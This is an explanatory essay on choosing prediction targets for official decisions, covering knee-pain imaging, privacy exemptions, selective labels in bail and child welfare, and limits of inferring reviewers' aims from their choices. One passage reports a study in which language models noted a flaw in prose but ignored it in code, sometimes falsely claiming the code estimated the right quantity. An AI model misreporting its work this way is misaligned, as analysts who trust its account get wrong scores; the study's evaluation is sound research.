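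The researchers trained a neural network to predict, from knee X-rays, the pain that patients had reported in a questionnaire, on a scale from 0 to 100. They trained it on 25,049 images of 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 other patients. Pain was the main target, but the network was also trained to predict radiologists' findings as a secondary task, including the grade and 18 other features.

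In the test group, Black patients' pain was on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Among patients with the same grade, the difference was still 9.7 points, so the grade explained about 9 per cent of the gap (confidence interval 3 to 16 per cent). Among patients with the same score from the network, the difference was 6.1 points, so the score explained 43 per cent (33 to 56 per cent). The score also explained more of the gaps by income and education than the grade did.

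| Gap in reported pain | Explained by the radiologists' grade | Explained by the network's score |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher incomes | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

This network would have failed a test based on agreement with radiologists. When Pierson and colleagues sorted its scores into five categories, each the same size as the corresponding grade, the category matched the radiologists' grade only 49 per cent of the time. They also trained a network of the same design to predict the grade, and its predictions accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in grades. Anyone who used radiologists as the reference standard would have preferred the second network, even though at best it would have missed whatever the grade left out.

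One objection is that reported pain is a poor measure of what is wrong with a knee. Two people with identical knees may give different answers because one is depressed, sleeps badly or reads the questionnaire differently. If Black patients face more stress, their answers will reflect it, and a network trained on those answers might count the effects of stress as knee damage.

The reply is that the network sees only the X-ray. Write a patient's reported pain as k + e, where k is the part that comes from the knee and e is everything else. A network trained to minimise squared error approaches the average pain among patients whose images look alike, which is

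E[k | image] + E[e | image].

If the image carries no information about e, the second term is the same for every patient, so the network can't use it to tell patients apart, however much e varies. Stress doesn't normally show up on a knee X-ray, so most of its effect averages out.

That reply fails if the X-ray reveals something connected with e. For example, if the network could tell a patient's race from the image, it could predict more pain for all Black patients and seem to explain the racial gap without having learned anything about knees. When Pierson and colleagues held race, income and education constant, a one-point difference in the network's score still went with a 0.83-point difference in reported pain, compared with 0.94 points without those controls. The score also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial, income and educational group.

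Better evidence comes from an experiment the researchers ran for another purpose. They retrained the network without any Black patients, so it couldn't learn that Black patients report more pain. It still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, which is hard to account for unless the grade misses something real. Networks trained on equally large sets that included Black patients explained 4.9 times as much as the grade on average. The researchers attribute the improvement to the diversity of the training data, and Black patients' knees may well have painful features that are rarer in other people's. But this comparison can't rule out that some of the improvement came from the networks detecting patients' race.

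The network's score explained only 16 per cent of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10 per cent for the grade, and Pierson and colleagues could not determine which features of the knee the network used. To see whether the result would hold at other hospitals, they trained the network on four of the five recruitment sites, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each site. On average, the score explained 31 per cent of the racial gap in pain and the grade explained 7 per cent. But all five sites belonged to one American study, and they called for tests on independent populations.

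Whether pain is the better target depends on the decision. Surgeons are more likely to offer a knee replacement to patients with high grades. If they used the network's score instead, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery would rise from 11 to 22 per cent. But the study did not observe whether those patients would do well after an operation, which a surgeon also needs to know. The old grade may be the right target for a researcher comparing X-rays with those from fifty years ago.

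### Naming a person and invading that person's privacy

One exemption in the US Freedom of Information Act covers personnel, medical and similar files whose release would be a "clearly unwarranted invasion of personal privacy". An agency training a system to apply this exemption might pay annotators to answer the simpler question of whether a page names a person. They could answer in seconds and would almost always agree, so the labels would look excellent on the usual checks.

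The exemption instead requires an official to weigh how much privacy the person would lose against what the public would learn about the government's conduct. Releasing a page that names the minister who signed a contract would not seriously invade anyone's privacy. A page with no names may still describe the illness of the only midwife in a small town, whom all her neighbours would recognise.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 pages, and release would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy for 120 of them.

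| | Release would be an unwarranted invasion | Release would not be | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page names a person | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Page names nobody | 20 | 580 | 600 |

A system that detects names perfectly will flag 400 of the 1,000 pages and agree with the annotators' label on every page. But it will apply the exemption correctly to only 680 pages. It will wrongly withhold 300 and release 20 that expose someone, and it will make these 320 errors even though the annotators made no mistakes in labelling names.

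It is hard to predict which way the annotators would err if the agency asked them the legal question instead. In the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues, people gave the benefit of the doubt to whoever might have broken the rule, so they found fewer violations. In a privacy case, disclosure might hurt the person named in the file, and giving that person the benefit of the doubt means withholding more. Withholding might hurt the requester too, but the annotator is less likely to picture them.

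Changing the question on the form isn't enough either. An annotator who sees only the page can't tell whether the person named has died, whether the information is already public, or what the requester hopes to learn about the agency. Many annotators will probably answer an easier question instead, and mark every page with a name as an invasion of privacy. The agency's "unwarranted invasion" column would then still record whether the page named someone. The agency could check for this by asking annotators for their reasons, as Balagopalan and colleagues did. If nearly every reason is that the page contains a name, the annotators have answered the easier question.

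## Outcomes that past decisions keep out of sight

An office that doesn't want to copy its reviewers could train a system to predict what happens after each decision, but past decisions limit which outcomes are on record. Bail judges, for example, decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, partly by guessing whether the defendant would come back to court. A system trained to predict missed court dates could learn only from released defendants, because jailed defendants had no chance to miss one. The records don't show how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

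Himabindu Lakkaraju and her colleagues described this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). *Selective labels* are outcomes recorded only when a past decision allowed them to occur. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan, and an office that withholds a document never learns whether releasing it would have hurt anyone.

Judges try to jail the people they think will abscond, so the released defendants, whose outcomes are recorded, are probably safer than those jailed, possibly in ways the records don't show. A system trained on the released defendants then has to score people like those the judges jailed. The missing outcomes would do little damage if judges released defendants at random, because those released would be a fair sample of everyone arrested.

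### When the decision changes the outcome

Sometimes every case has a recorded outcome, but the decision changed that outcome. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) calls this *decision dependency*. A well-known example comes from 1990s research on predicting which pneumonia patients would die. In the hospital records, patients with asthma died less often than others. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used predictions based on these records to send low-risk patients home would have sent home some of the patients who most needed hospital care.

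Zhang and Coston's main example is child welfare. A hotline worker who takes a call about a child decides whether to *screen in* the case, which means opening an investigation that may lead to counselling, home visits and other help. The worker wants to know how much danger the child would be in if nobody investigated. Harm is hard to observe, so the researchers instead measure whether someone refers the child to the hotline again within six months.

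Write X for the recorded features of a case, T for the decision (1 for screened in, 0 for screened out) and Y for the recorded outcome (1 for a second referral). Let Y(0) be what would happen to the child if the agency screened the case out, and Y(1) what would happen if it screened the case in. Only one of these ever happens to a given child. The worker needs

E[Y(0) | X],

the average outcome for children with features X if the agency screened all of them out. Ordinary training on the agency's records approaches E[Y | X] instead, the average recorded outcome, which mixes children who got help with children who didn't. If the agency screened in a share p of the children with features X, and this lowered those children's risk by d on average, then

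E[Y | X] = E[Y(0) | X] − p·d.

The recorded risk therefore understates the risk children would face without help, and it does so most for the kinds of children whom the agency investigated most often and helped most. Zhang and Coston based their example on data from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers screened in about half the cases for investigation. The estimated rate of second referrals would be 30 per cent if the agency screened out every case and 20 per cent if it screened in every case. The recorded rate was 25 per cent (0.30 − 0.5 × 0.10).

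Gaps that differ between groups can reverse the groups' order, even when the average gap is only five points. Suppose an agency gets 1,000 calls about young children and 1,000 about teenagers, and its services greatly help the families of young children but don't help the families of teenagers at all.

| | Young children | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Screened in | 800 | 200 |
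| Risk of a second referral if screened out | 60% | 30% |
| Risk of a second referral if screened in | 10% | 30% |
| Second referrals among those screened out | 120 | 240 |
| Second referrals among those screened in | 80 | 60 |
| Recorded rate | 20% | 30% |

A model trained on all 2,000 records will score the young children at 20 per cent and the teenagers at 30. If the agency can investigate 1,000 cases and takes the highest scores, it will investigate every teenager and no young children. It can then expect 900 second referrals, 600 among the young children and 300 among the teenagers. The workers also investigated 1,000 cases, and their decisions led to 500 second referrals. Investigating all the young children would have led to 400. The model would still pass an ordinary accuracy test, because 20 and 30 per cent were the rates of second referral while the workers were deciding.

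### Two assumptions and two formulas

Analysts can sometimes recover E[Y(0) | X] from the same records. They have to make two main assumptions. The first, *conditional ignorability*, is that among children with the same recorded features, the decision to screen in had nothing to do with what would have happened if the agency had screened the child out. The second, *overlap*, is that the agency screened out at least some children of every kind for which it wants a prediction. In symbols, p₀(X), the probability that a child with features X was screened out, has to be greater than zero. (Zhang and Coston also assume that a screened-out child's recorded outcome is Y(0), and that decisions about one child don't affect another.)

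Under these assumptions, the screened-out children can stand in for everyone with the same features:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0].

The analyst trains only on the screened-out cases. In the example, 120 of the 200 screened-out young children came back, as did 240 of the 800 screened-out teenagers. The scores become 60 per cent for young children and 30 per cent for teenagers, which are correct and in the right order.

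The other formula keeps all the cases but weights them. Each screened-out case gets the weight w = 1/p₀(X), each screened-in case gets a weight of zero, and

E[Y(0) | X] = E[wY | X].

The agency screened out one young child in five, so each screened-out young child counts five times, and the 120 second referrals become 600 among 1,000 children. Each screened-out teenager counts 1.25 times, so 240 second referrals become 300. The two formulas give the same answer here, but they can differ with real data and imperfect models. The weighted version becomes unstable when p₀(X) is small, because a few cases then get very large weights.

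Ignorability fails if the workers acted on something they didn't record. Suppose a worker hears panic in a caller's voice and screens the case in, but nobody enters "panic" in the database. The calls about the 200 young children the agency screened out were then the calmer ones, so the risk for young children as a whole is higher than 60 per cent. The records can't show this because the outcomes that would show it never happened.

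Overlap fails if the agency screened in every young child. The first formula then has no cases to average, and the second divides by zero. The software will still score young children, but only by extrapolating from teenagers.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail with selective labels, even if the experts used no unrecorded information. The more consistently experts decide one kind of case, the fewer outcomes are available for the alternative decision. The paper proposes adding the experts' decision to the data as the label wherever they are consistent. This is reasonable if their consistency comes from expertise, and the paper also suggests using the method to evaluate a system when that is uncertain. But training on these labels teaches a system to imitate experts in the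 cases where nobody can check them. Reviewers may consistently protect informants and also consistently black out names that are already published, and the method would label both decisions as correct.

### New York's bail judges

In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues, including Lakkaraju, published a study that avoids some of these problems. It used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had released about 74 per cent of them before trial, and about 15 per cent of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained a model on the released defendants to predict missed court dates from each defendant's current charge, criminal record and age.

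The model could identify risky defendants. Judges had released nearly half of the 1 per cent it scored as riskiest, and 56 per cent of those released failed to appear. But this doesn't prove that the model would make better decisions than the judges. A judge might jail a defendant with a short record because he shouted in court that he would never come back. The model would recommend releasing him, and because he was jailed, no recorded outcome would show that the recommendation was wrong.

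The researchers used differences between judges to deal with this. Defendants in New York largely come before whichever judge is on duty, so judges get similar mixes of cases, but some release many more people than others. Suppose one judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a stricter one releases 80 out of a similar 100. The researchers can use the model to pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and treat them as jailed. The court has a recorded outcome for each of the remaining 80, so the researchers can compare their missed court dates with those of the strict judge's 80 without guessing what any jailed person would have done. Lakkaraju and colleagues call this method *contraction*, and it works even if the judges have information that the model lacks.

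The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed about 7 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth, and their rate of missed court dates was about 10 per cent lower. If the model had picked the extra defendants to jail, and picked the same number, the rate would have been about 20 per cent lower.

Contraction can only test jailing more people than the lenient judges did. To estimate what would happen if the model made every decision, Kleinberg and colleagues had to fill in outcomes for jailed defendants using released defendants with the same recorded features, which requires something close to ignorability. Under that assumption, they estimated that the model could reduce missed court dates by up to about 25 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to about 42 per cent without more missed dates. These are the study's best-known figures, but the contraction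 result is more reliable because it assumes less. All of the figures come from simulations.

The study also tested a model that copied the judges. The researchers trained it on the same information to predict whether a judge would release each defendant, and then selected for release the defendants it rated most likely to be released. If seeing the defendants and hearing the lawyers had helped the real judges, they should have beaten a model that had only the file, but the model did much better than they did. The things that made judges depart from their usual policy, such as a bad mood or a defendant's appearance, seem to have been mostly noise, as Goldberg found with clinical psychologists. The model trained on outcomes did better still, because the model that copied the judges had also picked up their shared misjudgements about who was risky.

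One objection is that judges may have goals other than getting every defendant to court. They may release someone who is likely to abscond because he is harmless, and jail someone who would certainly turn up because they think he would hurt his wife in the meantime. A model that predicts missed court dates would then outperform the judges on a measure they weren't trying to optimize.

Kleinberg and colleagues held the number of people in jail constant in their comparisons, so a judge's general strictness can't explain the results. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, but in case they had other aims, the researchers checked other outcomes too. They found that the model could reduce every category of crime they looked at, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in jail.

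This reply works well for aims that show up in the data. It is weaker for a judge who releases a risky defendant because the defendant would otherwise lose his job or leave his children with nobody to look after them. Later research by the MIT economist Ashesh Rambachan examined more directly whether judges and other decision-makers make systematic prediction mistakes. According to The Jerusalem Post, it found that letting algorithms make some of the judges' decisions could improve outcomes for defendants. So at least some of the gap likely comes from judges' mistakes, though it is harder to say how much.

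### Asking language models to build the predictor

An agency that wants to predict outcomes may now ask a language model to write the code. The person asking may not know about decision dependency and may accept whatever prediction target the model's code uses. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which expert analysts worked with AI agents that had randomly assigned preferences about how to do the analysis. The analysts followed these preferences in 86 per cent of the choices.

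Zhang and Coston therefore tested whether 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic would spot the problem. They tested six in August 2026 and five newer ones in late September. The models had to write code to predict second referrals from a child-welfare hotline, patients' medical costs, or jobseekers' earnings. In each case the decision-maker needed to know what would happen without the intervention (an investigation, a care programme or job training). The hotline and patient records were synthetic.

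Each request included a task description, a list of the variables and their meanings, and ten rows of data. The researchers wrote seven versions, from one with no hint to one that gave the target, the ignorability assumption and the procedure, and sent each version to each model 30 times per dataset. They accepted code that trained only on people who hadn't received the intervention, code that weighted those people correctly, and code that used the decision as an input and then set it to "no intervention" when making predictions. Another language model scored the code, which nobody ran. One of the researchers checked 105 of the scores for the newer models' code and agreed with all but one.

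| Responses with an accepted procedure | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| August models, no hint | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| September models, no hint | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| August models, effect of the decision described | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| September models, effect of the decision described | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| August models, target, assumption and procedure given | 99% | 100% | 99% |
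| September models, target, assumption and procedure given | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The prompts in the middle two rows explained in ordinary language what the predictions were for and that the intervention might change the outcome, but didn't name the target. That explanation was enough for the newer models. Without it, even they usually failed on child welfare, and 31 of the 34 successful responses came from two of the five, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The employment data are famous among economists who study how to measure the effects of training programmes. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did better on those data because their training data included that literature.

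Some of these failures are more serious than others. In the child-welfare task without a hint, the models had the information they needed, because the list of variables included a note that screened-in families received services. About half the cases were screened in, so ignoring those services could distort the scores badly. The request was for a model of second referrals to inform future screening, though, and code that predicts recorded second referrals literally satisfies the first part of it. In the health data, fewer than 1 per cent of patients were in the care programme. Leaving them in the data would probably change most predictions very little, so the 2 per cent success rate is less alarming than it looks. Even correct code for the health task predicts what patients would cost, which is a poor proxy for how ill they are.

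Many responses described the problem in the explanation and then ignored it in the code. Among newer models given no hint, this happened in 57 per cent of child-welfare responses, 40 per cent of health responses and 14 per cent of employment responses. In about two-thirds of these responses, the model also warned that its code did not estimate outcomes without the intervention. An analyst who ran the code without reading the warning would get the wrong scores and not know to ask for better code.

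A false assurance is worse than a warning that the analyst might overlook. When the prompt described the effect of the decision, 8 per cent of the August models' responses were misleading, nearly always because they included a false claim that the code estimated the right quantity. For the September models, this happened in 2 of 1,350 responses.

The near-perfect scores in the last two rows show only that the models chose a suitable procedure. Training on people who didn't receive the intervention gives the right answer if ignorability and overlap hold, but the models rarely mentioned these assumptions. When the prompt simply told them to train on those people, 2 per cent of the August models' correct responses and 21 per cent of the September models' named any such assumption. The analyst has to find out how the officials made their decisions and whether they relied on anything that isn't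 in the file, because a language model can't do that with ten rows of data.

### What a disclosure office gets to see

In disclosure review, Y(0) is the harm that would follow if the office released a document, and the office can observe it only for documents it released. An easy mistake is to build a database with a "harm occurred" column and enter "no" for every withheld document, even though Y(0) is unknown for those documents.

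Suppose an office has 1,000 passages that would identify an informant. It withholds 990 and releases ten by mistake, and five of the ten lead to threats. It also has 1,000 passages about travel expenses, releases them all, and gets ten justified complaints. Across all passages in the database, the harm rate is 0.5 per cent for the informant passages and 1 per cent for the travel expenses, so a system trained on it would treat the informant passages as safer to release. Counting only released passages raises the informant rate to 50 per cent, which is far more sensible, but that figure rests on ten cases that exist only because the office made mistakes and that may not resemble the other 990.

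Overlap is therefore greatest among the documents that matter least. Reviewers release some documents containing old diplomatic gossip, junior officials' names or drafts of policies that have since been published, and withhold others like them, so an office might learn something from what happened next. Reviewers almost never release an informant's identity or the design of a weapon. For these, an office has little to learn from except the reviewers' own judgement and the occasional leak, later release or successful appeal.

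Even for released documents, the office sees only some of the harm. A person whose medical details appear in a file may complain within days, and a company will soon notice that a competitor has its prices. But a foreign intelligence service that works out a source's name from a declassified cable has good reason to keep quiet. If the source disappears two years later, the disappearance may never be connected with the cable. The absence of known harm is therefore fairly good evidence that a release did not expose private information or commercial secrets, but much weaker evidence that it did not damage national security.

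An office could try the bail study's method. If it assigns documents to reviewers more or less at random, and some reviewers release more than others, it could test whether a model would have picked out the lenient reviewers' harmful releases. This would be difficult because harm is so rare. About 15 per cent of released defendants missed a court date, so a few thousand cases were enough to show a pattern. If one release in 5,000 leads to harm that someone traces back to it, a reviewer who releases 900 pages out of 1,000 can expect 0.18 harmful releases and a stricter one who releases 800 can expect 0.16, a difference so small that it would take millions of pages to detect.

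Ignorability may be somewhat more plausible for documents than for defendants, because the system can read the same page as the reviewer. It still fails if reviewers use information that isn't on the page, for example by calling the department that wrote the document or remembering that a man named in it is still working undercover.

The harm done by withholding is at least as hard to see. If an office wrongly withholds a report on an unsafe bridge, the journalist who asked for it doesn't write the story, and the people who drive over the bridge don't know the report exists. A system trained on recorded harm would therefore learn from some of the damage caused by releasing documents and almost none of the damage caused by withholding them. Unless the developer added a separate penalty for withholding, releasing nothing would look like the safest policy.

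An office can still check whether a document was responsive or exempt when the answer depends on the document's contents and existing facts. A senior official can judge a sample of withheld pages again, regardless of the first reviewer's decision. When an exemption depends on the harm that release would cause, the official can look up whether the informant is alive or the information is already public, but must still predict the harm, and no record can confirm that prediction.

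## Why decisions alone do not separate a reviewer's aims from mistakes

If a disclosure office can't rely on its reviewers' decisions and can't observe most of the harm that follows from them, it could instead have a system work out what the reviewers were trying to achieve, then pursue that aim without repeating their mistakes. Computer scientists call working out the aim *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means finding the goals that best explain a record of someone's choices.

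The method has worked on a very large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this research and its older counterpart in economics. It describes a model that learned from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The model's recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

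But travellers mostly know what they want from a route and are fairly good at getting it. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano accepts that the method works in narrow domains like driving, where people act more or less rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He doubts it would work for designing a city or running a company. Disclosure review is narrower than either, but reviewers' errors are not simple.

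### One record, two unknowns

A reviewer's decisions depend on what the reviewer wants and on how the reviewer gets from there to a decision. The way of deciding includes estimates of risk, habits, fatigue and fear. Write R for the aim, expressed as a score for every possible decision on every file, and p for the way of deciding, which takes an aim and produces decisions. The decisions are then

π = p(R).

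The office sees π and wants R, but it doesn't know p either.

Suppose a reviewer withholds every borderline file, meaning one with a 5 to 50 per cent chance of harming someone if released. Let the public benefit of releasing a file be 1 and the harm, if it happens, be H. A reviewer who weighs only these two will release a file when hH is less than 1, where h is the chance of harm. If H is 20, the cut-off is 5 per cent, so one explanation for the reviewer's decisions is that they give the harm 20 times as much weight as the benefit.

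Another explanation is that the reviewer rates harm at only 2 (H = 2) but fears blame for a harmful release and expects no blame for withholding a file. If the fear of blame adds a weight B to each harm, the reviewer releases a file when h(H + B) is less than 1. With B at 18, the cut-off for h is again 5 per cent.

| | Rates harm highly | Fears blame |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on harm, H | 20 | 2 |
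| Weight on blame, B | 0 | 18 |
| The reviewer releases a file if the chance of harm is below | 5% | 5% |
| Release does more good than harm, by the reviewer's own values, below | 5% | 50% |
| Net value of releasing 1,000 files with a 20% chance of harm | −3,000 | +600 |

These explanations predict the same decision on every file but call for opposite corrections. If the reviewer rates harm highly, the mistakes to look for are risky files the reviewer thought were safe and released, so a better system would withhold more. If the reviewer fears blame, a better system would release the borderline files. Any H and B that add up to 20 fit the record equally well. More files would allow a more precise estimate of the sum, but would not separate H from B.

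### Any aim fits any record

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general, even when the learner already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. For any decisions π and any aim R, there is a way of deciding p such that p(R) = π.

To prove this, let p be the method that ignores the aim it receives and always outputs π. It produces the observed decisions whatever the aim, so the decisions can't rule out any aim.

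More data of the same kind therefore can't help, because the theorem holds even when the learner has all of it. Christiano makes the same assumption in his "easy" version of the problem, where the learner has unlimited computing power and a table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. An archive of ten million disclosure decisions is a tiny part of such a table, and Christiano considers the problem wide open even with the whole table.

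Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. A perfectly rational person would make the same choices if every score in R were doubled, but this ambiguity is harmless because the best decisions stay the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a wider family of aims that would all lead a near-perfect expert to behave identically. Observing perfect choosers in enough different environments can narrow that family down. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this can fail when the person's way of deciding may be faulty.

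A system that can't rule out any aim can't guarantee a good result. Suppose it must withhold or release a single file, and the decision that serves the true aim scores 1 while the other scores −1. If the system withholds with probability x, its expected loss compared with the best decision is 2(1 − x) if withholding was right and 2x if releasing was right. One of these is always at least 1, which is half the worst possible loss, and tossing a coin keeps the larger of the two as small as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that extends this to longer series of decisions: for any policy, there is some aim under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

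### Preferring simple explanations

An explanation in which a reviewer's method of deciding doesn't depend on their aim looks contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this preference can separate aims from mistakes, measuring an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They construct three absurd explanations that fit any record of decisions.

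| Aim | Way of deciding |
|---|---|
| None: every decision scores 0 | Output the recorded decisions |
| Each recorded decision scores 1, any other scores 0 | Always choose the highest score |
| Each recorded decision scores −1, any other scores 0 | Always choose the lowest score |

The second row describes a perfect pursuer of one goal, and the third a perfectly perverse pursuer of the opposite goal.

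All three are about as short as an explanation can be. Any explanation of the decisions, including the true one, contains enough information to compute them, since one only has to apply p to R. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the decisions themselves. Each of the absurd explanations consists of that program and a few extra instructions. If the decisions take 10,000 bits to describe, the absurd explanations might take 10,050, and nothing could take much less than 10,000. (This assumes an ordinary programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation was a single symbol.)

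A sensible explanation of a reviewer's decisions still fits them if both the aim and the reviewer's skill at pursuing it are reversed. If a record fits a reviewer who wants to protect informants and is fairly good at it, it also fits one who wants to expose informants and is correspondingly bad at it. The reversed explanation is barely longer than the original. A system that accepted it and pursued the aim competently would release every informant's name.

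Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is considerably longer than the absurd ones. It has to specify which decisions are errors and how large each error is, and the decisions alone don't settle this. They can't prove the claim and call it a conjecture, but they support it with evidence that people disagree about what is rational. If the conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity might keep the reasonable explanation as a candidate, but it still wouldn't distinguish that explanation from its reverse.

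### What a wrong assumption does to the inferred aim

Practical software avoids this problem by assuming a particular p. The strictest assumption is that the person always chooses the best option. A looser assumption, *noisy rationality*, is that the person chooses better options more often, with probabilities proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the value of an option and β measures how reliably the person chooses the best one.

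In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how wrong each assumption can be before the learner draws false conclusions. If the learner assumes perfect choices, that assumption must hold exactly. If it assumes noisy rationality, it still reaches the right decisions as long as the person's best choice is also the most frequent one, whatever the exact pattern of mistakes. The second learner can therefore handle random errors, but not a systematic error that most reviewers make.

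In an earlier example, reviewers withheld 90 per cent of officials' names that were already public and 80 per cent of home addresses. Under noisy rationality, the odds of withholding equal e^(βΔ), where Δ is the advantage of withholding over releasing. The odds are 9 to 1 for the names and 4 to 1 for the addresses, so βΔ is about 2.2 and 1.4 respectively. The learner would infer that the reviewers cared more about withholding published names than about withholding home addresses, even though only the addresses were exempt.

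Skalse and Abate later measured the size of the resulting errors in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) and concluded that a very slightly wrong model of the person can lead a learner to infer a very wrong aim. For example, if hurried reviewers withhold 51 per cent of some group of files, the learner infers that they prefer withholding, and at 49 per cent it infers the reverse. A little pressure from a nervous manager could cause that difference, even on files where the right answer matters a great deal.

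The learner can also be wrong about what the reviewers were able to do. Skalse and Abate cite research in which false assumptions about a person's options were sometimes catastrophic. If an office's old software could withhold only whole pages, a learner that assumes reviewers could have redacted a single line will infer that they wanted to hide the whole page.

Leaving out a motive has a similar effect. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, warns that when a model omits something that influenced people, the inferred aim can wrongly include that influence. A model that omits fear of blame will fit the borderline files with H = 20. If fear of blame was the real cause, the model will then give harm ten times the weight the reviewer thought right.

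### Would a few modest assumptions be enough?

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly infer each other's aims and often agree, so they must share beliefs about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these shared beliefs *normative assumptions* and argue that nobody can derive them from observed behaviour alone. Even the fairly uncontroversial assumption that reviewers are not perfectly perverse rules out the reviewer who wants to expose informants and keeps failing.

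Other assumptions let a learner infer people's goals even from plans that fail. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, for example, assume in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people plan a little, act and then plan again. An error can even help reveal what someone wants if the learner knows what kind of error it is. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone who can risk falling into a hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person walks away whichever reward is larger, so their choice doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, revealing that preference.

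These assumptions deal well with absurd explanations, but decisions on the borderline files have two plausible ones. The reviewer may rate harm highly or may fear blame, and an ordinary person could sensibly act on either concern. If the office assumes that its reviewers pursue the public interest almost perfectly, the learner will favour the first explanation, because it involves no error. The office would then have assumed that its reviewers were not too cautious, when it wanted to find out whether they were.

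### Learning the pattern of errors

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to have software learn how people go wrong. They simulated characters moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some characters planned perfectly, while others misjudged risks, looked only a few steps ahead or planned inconsistently over time. Every type also had a version that chose its moves with some randomness. A neural network had to infer the rewards from the characters' behaviour. The researchers then calculated how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards.

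When the network was given the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks, the planner collected about 90 per cent on average. When the network was given none but was first trained to imitate a perfect planner, the average was about 86 per cent. With neither the true rewards nor this training, it was about 3 per cent.

Yet the network without help predicted behaviour better. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it correctly predicted 72 per cent of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the network that had started from a perfect planner. A developer who chose the network that best matched observed choices would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about the aim.

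The experiment also gives some support to simple assumptions. For most of the biased characters that did not act randomly, software that assumed near-perfect planning and calculated the plans exactly recovered 96 to 99 per cent of the reward. Shah and colleagues suggest that a character who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, however clumsy the route. But when an otherwise perfect planner chose somewhat randomly, the same software recovered only about 9 per cent. A reviewer who wrongly withholds a file never ends up at the right answer, so disclosure has no equivalent of that final square.

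To supply the kind of help that worked best, an office could have senior officials settle a sample of files and then learn how its reviewers depart from those answers. The office would have to assume that reviewers err in the same way on the remaining files. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, and they did not test real people.

### What language models know about human error

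The theorem concerns inference from behaviour with no assumptions about the person, so there is a good objection to applying it directly to modern language models, which may well have learned many of the normative assumptions that people share. Their training text includes many descriptions of people making mistakes and of officials hiding documents to protect themselves, along with people's judgements about which behaviour is mistaken. A model could therefore probably suggest fear of blame as a motive without any hint.

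But general knowledge of people only gives the model a starting probability for each explanation, and the archive can't improve on it. By Bayes' rule,

odds after seeing the record = odds before × (probability of the record if the reviewer fears blame / probability of the record if the reviewer rates harm highly).

Both explanations predict the same record, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A model that starts at 3 to 1 in favour of fear of blame will still be at 3 to 1 after a million files. The judgements the model learned from text also conflict. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

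Further training on people's choices doesn't separate their aims from their mistakes. Christiano notes that a perfectly accurate model of a person leads only to imitation, since its accuracy doesn't show which parts of the behaviour to discard. Developers also train language models on people's preferences between pairs of answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such comparisons only partly determine the underlying aim, so the learned reward does not measure people's welfare without further assumptions.

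### Asking reviewers and changing their incentives

Asking reviewers why they withheld the borderline files would give the office new evidence, but the answers help only if the office assumes something about reviewers' honesty and self-knowledge, because Christiano's table already includes a person's reply to any question. A reviewer who fears blame has a reason to cite the risk of harm instead, and may sincerely believe it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people reported different values depending on the order of the questions, and studies in which people overlooked their own biases.

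Reasons are still worth collecting because many contain facts that a colleague can check, such as whether an informant is still alive. Checking these facts will show whether the stated reason holds, though it won't reveal the reviewer's motive. The office can also take part of its aim from disclosure law instead of inferring all of it from its reviewers. The law sets out the grounds for withholding information, and protecting the reviewer from blame is not among them.

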